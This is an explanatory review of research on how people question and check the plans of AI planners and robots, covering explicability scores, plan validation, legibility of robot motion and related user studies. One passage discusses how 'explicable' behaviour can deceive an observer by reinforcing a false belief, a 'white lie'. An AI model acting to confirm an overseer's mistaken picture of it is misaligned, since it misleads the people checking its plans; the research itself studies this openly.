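# How humans question and check the plans of AI systems and robots

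## What is a plan, and what does it mean to check one?

Many robots and AI systems work out what they will do before they do it. For example, a delivery robot computes its route, and a coding assistant lists its proposed changes to a program. A person can then read the steps, ask about them, change them or refuse them before anything happens. Most of the exact terms for describing these plans and checks come from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Much of the rest comes from robotics and the study of how people work with machines. The subject has recently expanded to include language-model agents, which are AI systems that are built on a large language model and use tools to carry out tasks.

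*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A planning model has five parts: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal usually describes only part of the final state. For example, if the goal is for a package to reach an office, the robot can end up anywhere.

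An agent can carry out action *a* in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that all the action's preconditions are among the facts true in *s*. The new state is (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*), which removes the facts the action makes false and adds those it makes true. A plan is a sequence of such actions (some planners leave the order partly open), and its cost is the sum of their costs. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the final state satisfies the goal. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost.

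### A delivery with four routes

Suppose a robot has to take a package from a depot to an office at the far end of a building. The person who sends the robot has an outdated map, but the robot's planning model has the current facts.

| Route | On the person's map | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 4 minutes | 12 minutes, because of rubble |
| Middle corridor | 6 minutes | Impassable: the door is locked |
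| South corridor | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Freight lift | Broken | Repaired, and would give a 7-minute route, but reserved until noon |

The robot sets out well before noon and goes south. It is easy to see why from the right-hand column. "Carry the package along the middle corridor" has an unlocked door among its preconditions, and that fact is missing from the starting state, so no valid plan can include the action. The lift fails in the same way until noon. That leaves north at 12 minutes and south at 9. (Waiting for the lift would pay only in the last two minutes before noon, since the wait plus 7 minutes has to come to less than 9.)

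The plan looks like a mistake to the person, because their map shows a 4-minute route and the robot seems to waste five minutes. A person's mental model is what they believe about the task and the agent, and therefore what plan they expect. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati argue that explanations are needed because the best plan in the robot's model may not be the best in the person's mental model when the two differ. In their test case, which is much like the delivery, a robot explores a building after a disaster while a commander outside works from the old map. Rubble has closed some paths, and new ones have opened. Reporting every change would overwhelm the commander, so some of the mismatch is deliberate. The two models can also differ in other ways, for instance if the robot has lost an ability or its goal has changed.

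Surprise is weak evidence that a plan is bad. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an excellent move can surprise people as much as a poor one, giving the example of a toddler who finds the best move in a chess game. Researchers can measure how closely a plan matches what the observer expects, a property they call explicability, but a low score only means that the person will probably want to ask something.

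People can be puzzled by a plan even when their map is correct. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) separates the wrong mental model from a second difficulty, which is that people cannot search through alternatives the way a planner can. This hardly matters when there are only four routes. But if there are dozens of kinds of action and the plan is hundreds of steps long, someone could have every fact right and still not see why step 12 is there.

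### Computed plans and written plans

A planner, in the technical sense, is a program that takes a planning model and searches for a plan. The model is usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits it into a domain file, with the kinds of object and the available actions, and a task file, with the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The planner is not written for any particular domain, and by convention the model describes only which actions are possible, with no hints on how to choose between them. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, count this as an advantage for explanation, because someone who understands deliveries can read a delivery model without knowing how the search works.

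A language-model agent can produce a plan without any of this. For example, it might write "take the south corridor and hand the package to reception" without giving preconditions or costs. The reader then has to find out elsewhere whether the corridor is open.

Some recent language models plan well. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several of them on 360 newly generated PDDL tasks from eight domains. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The strongest conventional planner in the comparison, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per task on modest hardware. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-3.5, which is a few years older, solved none of the original tasks.

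The language models are not guaranteed to produce a valid plan, or to find one whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through a validator and discarded the failures, which they could do only because each task came with an explicit model. Without such a model, somebody has to read the plan and judge it.

Some systems, such as the one in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), combine language-model agents with formal PDDL planning. On a standard set of planning tasks, this raised the average success rate of a small model, GPT-5-mini, from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent, though Gemini-3-flash scored about 97 per cent either way. Software can check a plan against the formal description of the task. But if a language model also wrote that description, a person has to check whether it matches the request.

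### Valid, good, wanted

Checking a plan can mean checking whether it is valid, whether it is better than the alternatives, or whether it is what the person wanted. A plan can pass one of these checks and fail the next.

Validity is the easiest property to check when there is an explicit model. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a program that simulates a plan step by step and tests whether the preconditions and the goal are met. An earlier planning competition had used it on several thousand plans. In the delivery example, such a program would accept the north and south routes and reject the middle one. Plans are harder to check when they involve continuous change. If a battery drains at a changing rate, the program has to confirm that the charge never falls below the minimum between two steps, and it can do so only for certain kinds of equation.

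The north route is valid but, at 12 minutes, a poor choice. To show that south is the best plan, a program has to rule out every faster one. Planners can do this for many problems, and according to Corrêa and colleagues, conventional planners are still clearly better than language models at finding optimal plans. But planners can't prove a plan is optimal for every problem. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) studies problems that mix discrete steps with continuous change, where no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. When a planner finds no plan for one of these problems, it may be unclear whether none exists or the search missed it.

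Calling a plan "best" also requires a measure for comparing plans. Fox and colleagues note that one plan may take longer than another but cost less, so the ranking depends on how much the person asking values time and money. They report that in 2017, several planners for problems with timing and numerical quantities could minimise total duration, but almost none could minimise anything else. A person who wanted the cheapest plan might therefore get the fastest one instead.

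That is already partly a question of what the person wanted, which software lacks the information to check. Howey and colleagues observe that some goals are hard to express in any planning language because they are political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change. Sreedharan and colleagues go further and argue that a system's estimate of people's preferences always differs from their true preferences. Suppose the package contains laboratory glass and the south corridor has a rough floor. The plan is valid and takes the fewest minutes because the goal doesn't require the package to arrive unbroken, but the sender would still have stopped it.

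Validity and optimality are both relative to the model, so people also have to judge whether the model fits the world. If someone cancelled the lift reservation an hour ago but the robot's records still show it, a validator will approve the southern route and an optimal planner will confirm that no plan takes less than 9 minutes. Both results are correct according to the model, but not in the actual building. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method the robot's model may not be true, and that the robot can explain its plan only in terms of that model. A sender who knows about the cancellation can catch an error that the software can't detect. The same sender might also trust the old map, overrule a good plan and send the robot into the rubble.

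### Before, during and after

The obvious time to check a plan is before it is carried out. Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, tried this on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander that was lost on arrival in December 2003 and whose design was under consideration for another attempt. Their model of the lander had nearly 70 actions. In one example, a human planner drafts a sequence for examining a rock, and the validation software rejects it because the microscope is out of focus and the arm is in the wrong place when the imaging is due to start. The software proposes an extra step to fix each fault. It then stops, although the repaired plan may have new faults, so that the human can accept, reject or modify each round of repairs.

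Checking can continue while the agent acts. Fox and colleagues want planners to explain why a change of plan is necessary now, and why it isn't when something unexpected has happened. They describe robot software that extracts from a plan the facts it depends on and raises an alert when one of them changes. This checks whether the plan is still valid, but not whether it is still the best one. If a cleaning crew closed the south corridor halfway through the delivery, the software would raise an alert. If a crew cleared the north corridor, it presumably would not, because the southern plan never depended on the north corridor being blocked, even though a faster route might now be open.

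After the agent has acted, there is a record of what it observed and did at each step. The record comes too late to help with this package, but the sender can use it to correct the map or to find out that the robot's own records were wrong. The later a reviewer looks, the less they have to rely on predictions, but the fewer options they have for changing what happens.

Someone watching a robot at work may have no written plan to check, only the robot's movements. Roboticists use the word "legibility" for how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the agent's goal from what it has done so far. In research on language models, the word usually refers to whether a person can follow a text well enough to check it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), for example, grades a model's written reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning that the user can follow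 it without outside help. It grades separately whether all the necessary steps are there, so reasoning with missing steps can still get the top grade for legibility. From here on, legibility has the robotics meaning.

### Origins

Planning researchers were working on explanation well before "explainable AI" became a popular term. Their early work, usually called plan explanation, aimed to help people understand a finished plan by turning formal output into readable language, building interfaces for it, or showing how the steps depend on one another. A well-known method from 2012 explains why an action is in the plan by showing that it makes a fact true that a later action needs, and so on until the chain reaches the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues criticize much of this work as a "soliloquy", because the explanations were based on the planner's own model and presupposed that the listener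 shared it.

Explainable planning became a field of its own around 2017. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had recently launched a programme on explainable AI that focused mainly on machine learning. Fox and colleagues responded with a roadmap for planning. They argued that planners start with an advantage because they work from explicit models, and they set out six questions a planner should be able to answer. In the same year, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed explaining a plan by correcting the listener's mental model, which they called model reconciliation. A workshop on explainable planning followed at the field's main conference. In a 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues reported a burst of work on mental models and more willingness to test explanations on actual users.

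## How is it measured whether a plan matches what people expect?

The sender in the delivery example expects the robot to take the north corridor, but it goes south. An explicability score measures that mismatch. To compute it, researchers need a record of what people expect. They can ask people to react to plans action by action, or they can write a person's mental model as a second planning model and compute which plans follow from it.

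### Labelling the actions

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, started from the idea that people make sense of a series of actions by seeing what larger task each one serves. An observer labels every action with the task or tasks it seems to serve, and leaves the label empty if it seems to serve none. The score is then

explicability = (actions with at least one label) / (all actions in the plan)

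which runs from 0 to 1. In their example, a rover has to put a box in a storage area and observe two locations. It drives to a box and loads it, so the observer writes "collect". Then it drives away from the storage area, which is unexpected, but it could be heading for something it has to observe, so the observer writes "observe". Then it drives straight back again, and the observer leaves that action blank. One blank in a ten-step plan would give a score of 0.9.

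People can't label every plan a robot might consider, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do it. They used a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence partly based on its neighbours. Its inputs were each action and the facts true after it. In simulation, they trained it on 1,000 rover plans labelled by a fixed rule instead of people. On new plans, its predicted scores, which can't go above 1, were generally between 50 and 150 per cent of the correct ones, a wide margin.

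The test with people used a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavier than others but looked the same, so the robot's most efficient plan could look roundabout. The training set came from 23 problems with hand-labelled plans, which the researchers expanded to about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks. They then picked eight new problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each problem, one chosen for efficiency and the other with the learned score. They labelled 77.8 per cent of the actions in the most efficient plans and 97.3 per cent in the others. They also rated how comprehensible the plans were on a scale from 1 to 10, with averages of 6.92 for the most efficient plans and 9.65 for the others.

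The difference is large, but it comes from few people and from problems selected to show it. Participants also had only one label, "building tower", so they were marking whether each action helped with the tower, which is not quite the same as whether they expected it. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) object in *Explicability?* that someone can say what an action is for without having expected the plan. This happened with the rover's first detour, when the observer was surprised but still found a label. The delivery robot's southern plan would probably get a perfect score, because picking up the package, carrying it south and handing it over all obviously serve the delivery.

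### Distance from the expected plan

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, used three distances, each between 0 and 1, to compare the robot's plan with the plan a person expected. They assumed that people expect the plan that is optimal in their own mental model. If several plans are optimal, the comparison uses the one closest to the robot's.

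| Distance | Formula | Delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 − (distinct actions in both plans) / (distinct actions in either) | 0.5 |
| Causal links | 1 − (links in both plans) / (links in either) | 1 |
| States | For each step, 1 − (facts true in both plans) / (facts true in either), averaged over the longer plan; a step with no counterpart counts as 1 | 0 |

The sender expects "pick up, carry north, hand over" and gets "pick up, carry south, hand over". Two of the four distinct actions appear in both plans, so the action distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A causal link is a fact that one action makes true and the next action needs. Picking up the package makes it possible to carry it, and carrying it to the office makes it possible to hand it over. Each link includes the carrying action, which uses a different corridor in each plan, so the plans share no links and the causal-link distance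 is 1. If the model records only where the robot and the package are, the states match at every step because both corridors end at the office, and the state distance is 0.

The same plan can therefore look identical to the expected one or completely different, depending on which distance measure is used. The action distance also ignores order. In a simulated driving task, Kulkarni and colleagues had a car change lanes before turning on its indicator. This plan has the same actions as the normal one, so its action distance is 0, but any driver would find it strange.

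Kulkarni and colleagues used people's ratings to decide how much each distance should count. Twenty licensed drivers first answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave. All 20 wanted the indicator on before a lane change, for example. The researchers built the mental model from the majority answers, leaving out two questions that split the group. The drivers then marked each action in 40 simulated plans as explicable or not. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was trained to predict the resulting plan scores from the three distances. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores in the car task and 75 per cent in a second task with a delivery robot.

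A random forest can fit a small set of ratings closely, and the car task had only 159, so the results on new problems are more informative. Ten people rated plans for 13 new driving problems, and in all 13 they scored the plan found with the learned measure higher than the optimal plan. Nine people rated plans for eight new delivery problems and also scored the explicable plans higher. These results are averages over a group, and Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that expectations learned from a crowd are much use for one individual, because people can expect very different things from the same task. For example, the sender had an old map, and a colleague with a new one would have expected the south corridor.

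### Extra cost in the person's model

A simpler score measures how much worse the robot's plan looks to the person than the best plan, without comparing what the plans contain. If *C*(π) is the cost of the robot's plan in the person's mental model and *C*\* is the cost of the best plan in that model, the excess is *C*(π) − *C*\*. On the sender's map, south takes 9 minutes and north takes 4, so the excess is 5 minutes. The calculation doesn't use the north corridor's true time, which is 12 minutes.

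This measure is easy to compute, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that it assumes we know exactly how the person counts costs and that only cost affects their reaction. It also can't compare plans that the person thinks are impossible. After noon, for example, the robot could use the freight lift, but the sender believes the lift is broken, so that plan isn't valid in the sender's model and has no cost there.

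### What it costs to behave as expected

A planner can use any of these scores while it is choosing a plan. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as

minimise: cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan

where the cost comes from the robot's own model and α sets how much expectations count. With the excess in minutes as the distance, the southern plan scores 9 + 5α. The northern plan scores 12, because it is exactly what the sender expects. The robot goes south as long as α is below 0.6. Above that, it spends 12 minutes getting through the rubble in order to look normal.

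The robot needs both models for this. With only the sender's model, it could produce plans it cannot carry out, such as taking the middle corridor, which has a locked door.

The search is awkward because each added action can make a plan more or less explicable. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The plan looks fine until the last action. Another plan may look odd at first and make sense later, so a planner that stops at the first complete plan can miss a better one. Their method, reconciliation search, sets a cost limit and extends the partial plan with the best score so far. After finding a complete plan, it continues to collect others within the limit.

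In seven of the 13 driving problems, the explicable plan was less efficient than the optimal one. In the other six it was equally efficient, so the planner only had to choose the right plan from among the optimal ones. For the rover simulations, Zhang and colleagues reported plan lengths for a search guided by a related predictability score, which also raised explicability. Those plans were between 0.4 and 12 per cent longer across six trials.

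Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, describe a robot waiter that can't pass between two tables, though customers expect it to. They propose placing barriers so that customers expect the longer way round, which is the robot's best route. They note that too much restriction would make the robot useless, since a robot locked in a cage is perfectly explicable but can't serve anyone. They also assume that surprise fades when people see the same odd behaviour repeatedly, so designers have to weigh a one-off change to the room against a problem that shrinks over time. This assumption is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

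### Surprise as belief in an unknown model

Distances don't explain why an unexpected plan bothers people. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, propose that the observer starts to suspect they were wrong about the agent. In their account the observer has one or more explicit models of the agent, plus a further hypothesis, *M*₀, that none of them is right. *M*₀ gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random. The observer begins with little belief in *M*₀ and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The explicability of a behaviour τ is the belief left over for the explicit models:

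explicability(τ) ∝ 1 − P(*M*₀ | τ)

The account also needs the probability of each behaviour τ under an explicit model *M*. A common choice is P(τ | *M*) ∝ e^(−β*C*(τ)), which makes behaviours with a higher cost *C*(τ) less likely. A large β means the observer expects the agent to almost always choose a behaviour with the lowest cost, and β = 0 means they consider every behaviour equally likely.

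Suppose the sender starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that something is wrong with their picture of the robot, and β is 1 per minute. According to the map, the routes take 4, 6 and 9 minutes, so the chance of the robot going south is e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹), or about 0.6 per cent. Under *M*₀ it is 25 per cent, one route in four. When the robot turns south, the sender's suspicion jumps from 5 to 69 per cent. If it had gone north, the suspicion would have dropped to 1.5 per cent. A more forgiving sender, with β at 0.5, would end up only 19 per cent suspicious after the same trip south, so the score depends heavily on β, which somebody has to estimate. The lift no longer causes a problem, because the map gives that route a probability of zero and the suspicion goes to 100 per cent if the robot takes it.

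With a single explicit model and a complete plan, this measure reduces to the cost-based score. The observer's updated beliefs also give measures of legibility and predictability. Legibility is the probability the observer assigns to the agent's true goal, and predictability is the probability they assign to its actual remaining actions.

The Bayesian account differs from the distance scores in a testable way. If the sender's map showed three more corridors of 5 minutes each, the southern plan would still take 5 minutes longer than the best one, but the Bayesian account would rate it as more surprising because the robot had passed up more good options. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, an earlier version of the work, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested this with people recruited online. Participants saw two nearly identical maps,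 one of which allowed more routes to the goal, and rated how surprising the robot's path was from 0 to 10. The average rating was 8.23 on the map with more routes and 7.59 on the other (p = 0.04). This fits the Bayesian account, but the effect is small and based on the 22 people who remained after the researchers removed those who hadn't expected a straight path.

Another prediction was that a path should be equally unsurprising whether it fits one possible goal or two. Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 1.87 for one goal and 2.22 for two. The difference was not significant, but with about 30 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that the two are equally unsurprising.

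The clearest result came from a robot that took a very roundabout path. The path ruled out fetching the mail, so if coffee and mail were the only options, the goal had to be coffee. But the participants knew that the robot might have other tasks, and the map also showed a plant and a bin. Twenty-seven out of 30 concluded that its goal was neither coffee nor mail. When the robot took a more normal path, 28 out of 31 correctly said its goal was coffee. As the account predicts, people who see odd enough behavior seem to abandon their explanations instead of picking the least bad one.

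### What a low score tells a checker

The southern route is a good plan with a low score, but a plan can also surprise people because it has a real fault. In the second task used by Kulkarni and colleagues in 2016, the robot's lowest-cost plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. People rated such plans poorly and preferred separate trips, because the cup might tip over. Their concern was reasonable, because the robot's costs did not account for spills. The extra trips, which seem to serve only to make the plan explicable, could also keep the device from being ruined. The score does not distinguish this case from the southern route, because it compares the plan with the person's beliefs without checking either against the facts.

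High scores have the same weakness. If the robot went north, the sender would have no questions and would approve a 12-minute trip through rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that explicable behaviour can count as deception, because it reinforces a false belief about the agent, and say it might be called a "white lie". They also describe a milder version in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to expectations, so the robot would still go south.

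Expected behaviour can also be dangerous. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) notes that earlier methods could produce explicable but unsafe behaviour, and lets the designer set a safety bound that the plan has to respect. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to agents that learn how to behave instead of computing a plan from a given model. In both methods, safety is a separate requirement from matching expectations.

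For a person checking a plan, the score is more useful as a guide to where to ask questions. Labels are better than distances for this because they point to particular actions, whereas a distance is a single number for the whole plan. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses surprise to pick out the actions that need explaining, for robots whose software explicitly represents their beliefs, goals and current intentions. The robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect after each action, because they follow from the order, because they usually go together, or because the person has seen them in sequence before. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot keeps it in the plan, explains it and adds it to the list. For example, a robot tidying a kitchen drives to the dishwasher for no obvious reason, and explains that it is going to open the door,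 which is closed.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

All of these methods need people to supply labels, ratings or a mental model, but a language model might be able to predict people's reactions instead. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tested this in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), using 20 short descriptions of robot behaviour, five about explicability and the rest about related properties such as legibility. They asked 100 people and two OpenAI models whether an observer would see the behaviour as having the property. GPT-4's answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

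Then the researchers added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got one of the 20 right. In a version with a real robot on video, blurred so that viewers couldn't make it out, 15 out of 20 people correctly chose "can't say". GPT-4 also did worse when the researchers added an irrelevant detail to the description, a label on the robot that the observer hadn't read. These were models from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The method is still useful, because agreement on the plain descriptions had hidden the problem.

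Two papers give more reason to check each use separately. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gave language models the same material as participants in a study of how people revise political beliefs. The models reproduced several of the overall patterns but differed from one another, and the paper concludes that researchers have to check each model against human data for each hypothesis. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) had language models fill in standard questionnaires about conversations between people and robots. Their ratings of engagement were valid, but their ratings of strangeness were not, across models and types of input. The study covered conversations, not task plans, but strangeness is close to what an explicability score is meant to measure.

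Even a very good stand-in would need information about what the particular person believes. A language model given only the current floor plan would have no reason to rate the south corridor as surprising. It would need the sender's old map, and if the robot's designers had that map, they could compute the expected plan directly.

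## How soon can an onlooker tell what a robot is going to do?

Explicability scores mostly apply to plans that someone can see as a whole. But a person next to a robot arm has usually seen only the start of a movement, and needs to know what the arm is reaching for while there is still time to stop it.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as the same. Legible motion reveals the goal early, whereas predictable motion matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable motion to the usual handwriting people use in a diary, which their friends would expect, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting they use for something another person has to read.

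A movement that people expect often also makes the robot's goal clear. If a cup stands alone on a table, reaching straight for it is both expected and unmistakable. If there is a second cup close by, people who knew which cup the robot was reaching for would still expect a straight reach, but the first half of the movement would fit the other cup almost as well. Curving away from the other cup makes the goal clear sooner, though few people would predict the curve.

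### Inferring the goal from the start of a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect robots to move efficiently. A goal then becomes less likely the more of a detour the robot would have made if it were heading there:

P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × e^(−extra cost to *G*)

extra cost to *G* = cost of the path so far + lowest cost of getting from here to *G* − lowest cost of getting from the start to *G*

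P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if paths become exponentially less likely as their cost rises. The exact calculation sums over every path the robot might take from its current position to each goal. That sum is hard to compute, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate it using only the lowest-cost path.

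Suppose a robot has two equally likely goals, A and B, each 10 units from the start, and paths are compared only by distance. The robot is heading for A. After 2 units of the direct path, it has 8.0 units left to A and would have 8.5 left to B. The extra distance is 2 + 8.0 − 10 = 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. If the robot instead spends its first 2 units on a path bent away from B, it has 8.2 units left to A and 9.2 to B. The extra distances are then 0.2 and 1.2, so the probability of A is 0.73, but the robot travels 0.2 units farther than on the direct path.

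If it then heads straight for A, the probabilities develop like this:

| Distance travelled | Probability of A, direct path | Probability of A, bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes early, which is when an observer needs it. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives more weight to the early moments:

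legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

A typical choice is *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. Using only the four moments in the table, with weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2, the direct path scores 0.76 and the bent path 0.83. The direct path scores higher on predictability, which is calculated as e^(−cost) for the whole path. The bent path has a cost of 10.2 units, so its predictability score is only 82 per cent of the direct path's.

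The result also depends on what the observer believed at the start. Someone who thought B was four times as likely as A would give A a probability of only 0.40 after 2 units of the bent path. They would still think B was more likely, even though the path was bent to show that the goal was A.

### Too much exaggeration

A planner that maximises the legibility score can produce absurd paths. If the robot in the example travels 10 units at 60 degrees to the direct line to A, on the side away from B, it ends up 10 units from A, no closer than when it started, and about 15 units from B. The formula still gives A a probability of 0.99. The detour makes no sense for either goal, but it makes even less sense for B, and the formula only compares the goals with each other.

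A real observer might decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. The Bayesian account of explicability allows for this by including the hypothesis that none of the observer's models is right, but the legibility formula has no such hypothesis. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, address this by limiting how far the robot may deviate. The planner looks for the most legible path whose total cost stays below a maximum, β. With a limit of 11 units, the robot in the example could still use the bent path but not the absurd one. They call the permitted range a "trust region" because they trust their model of the observer within it.

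To find out how much exaggeration to allow, researchers made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, ranging from the direct path to a very exaggerated one. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses. Each person watched one video, slowed down to 28 seconds, and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher. The average score rose with exaggeration up to a moderate level and then levelled off, though the researchers had expected it to fall beyond that point. People who watched the most exaggerated path tended to answer either very early or only at the end.

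That suggested a problem in the middle of the movement, so they showed the first half of three of the paths to another 90 people. Viewers of the moderately exaggerated path named the goal more accurately and more confidently than viewers of either the direct path or the most exaggerated one. Viewers of the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. So the limit has some support, but the evidence that exceeding it actually does harm comes from the smaller follow-up. The right value of β also has to be found for each situation, and possibly for each observer.

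Sometimes exaggeration can't help. If three objects stand in a row and the robot's goal is the middle one, a curve to either side suggests one of the others, so the direct path is the most legible.

### How people read the movements

In 2013, Dragan and colleagues tested the basic distinction on 432 people recruited online. The videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated how well the two matched. Others stopped the video when they knew the goal.

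People identified the goal sooner and more accurately from the legible movements. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given about 2.5. The effect was small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation. This may be partly because the movements didn't differ much. HERB's legible reach scored 0.67 on the formula and its predictable reach scored 0.63.

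The predictable movements matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another thought HERB would move one joint at a time. The formulas require a measure of what the observer considers efficient, and observers may not agree on one for an unfamiliar robot.

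Other research groups have proposed their own legibility scores. Some use only the robot's current distance from each goal, and one applies the original formula to the movement as it looks from where the observer is standing. Researchers usually test a new score by generating the path it rates highest and checking whether people guess the goal sooner than they do with an alternative. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, point out that comparing each pair of ten scores this way would take 45 experiments. Instead, they made a fixed set of movements by hand, showed people part of each one and recorded how many guessed the goal. Researchers can then test any score by checking whether it ranks the movements in the same order as those results.

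They used this method on ten scores from six papers, with videos of a real robot arm and a simulated one. How legible people found a movement depended on how much of it they had seen and on the viewing angle. Any score that ignores the angle has a practical problem, since a curve that helps someone in front of the robot may be barely visible to someone at its side.

### Working next to the robot

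How well people guess a robot's goal from a video is easier to measure than how well they work with the robot, but less useful to know. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with predictable, legible and functional motion. Functional motion reached the cup without collisions but could twist around on the way. The important order was the third, when the remaining cups stood close together.

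Participants recognised the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were much slower with functional motion than with either, but the researchers had deliberately picked its least legible examples. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

The whole task also took somewhat less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference was not significant. In the recordings, some participants started early but then paused to look back at the robot and check their guess, apparently because they were not yet ready to rely on it.

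Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called it "direct" or "efficient", although it was the less direct of the two. Another 16 people only watched videos and had no task that depended on guessing the cup. In about 70 per cent of their choices, they picked the predictable motion as the better match for what they had expected. People who find a robot easy to work with seem to decide afterwards that it moved as they expected, which makes questionnaires a poor way to measure predictability during a shared task.

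More recently, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) questioned whether the final goal is what people need to know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, they had 45 people repeatedly pass an oncoming robot in a hallway 2 metres wide. One version of the robot made its destination legible, which in a hallway means driving straight ahead, since a robot going to one end would not drive towards the other. Three other versions showed early which side they would pass on, and a fifth had no legibility term.

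The researchers measured how long before their closest point the person and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance. The average was 0.08 seconds when the robot made its destination legible and 0.28 seconds with no legibility term, but the difference was not significant. When the robot signalled which side it would pass on, the averages ranged from 1.16 to 1.63 seconds. This analysis was exploratory, and the robot also did more of the avoiding when it signalled a side, so the gain may not all come from people reading its intentions. Still, a version that chose its side at random before each encounter resolved conflicts about as early as one that adapted to the person.

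The difference didn't show up in the participants' own ratings of whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, which were statistically similar for all five versions. In a second study, 45 other people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between versions either, but the times did. They were 0.81 seconds without legibility and 1.78 and 2.35 seconds for the two side-signalling versions tested.

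Goyal and colleagues represent distraction by dividing the costs in the goal formula by a number λ, which is larger for a less attentive observer. In the example with goals A and B, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability that an observer of the bent path assigns to A from 0.73 to 0.62. An attentive observer of the direct path would also assign 0.62, so in this model this much distraction cancels out the benefit of the bent path.

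### From movements to task plans

Legibility and predictability also apply to plans made of separate actions. Legibility then depends on how many goals remain possible after each step, and predictability depends on how many ways of completing the plan remain possible once the goal is known.

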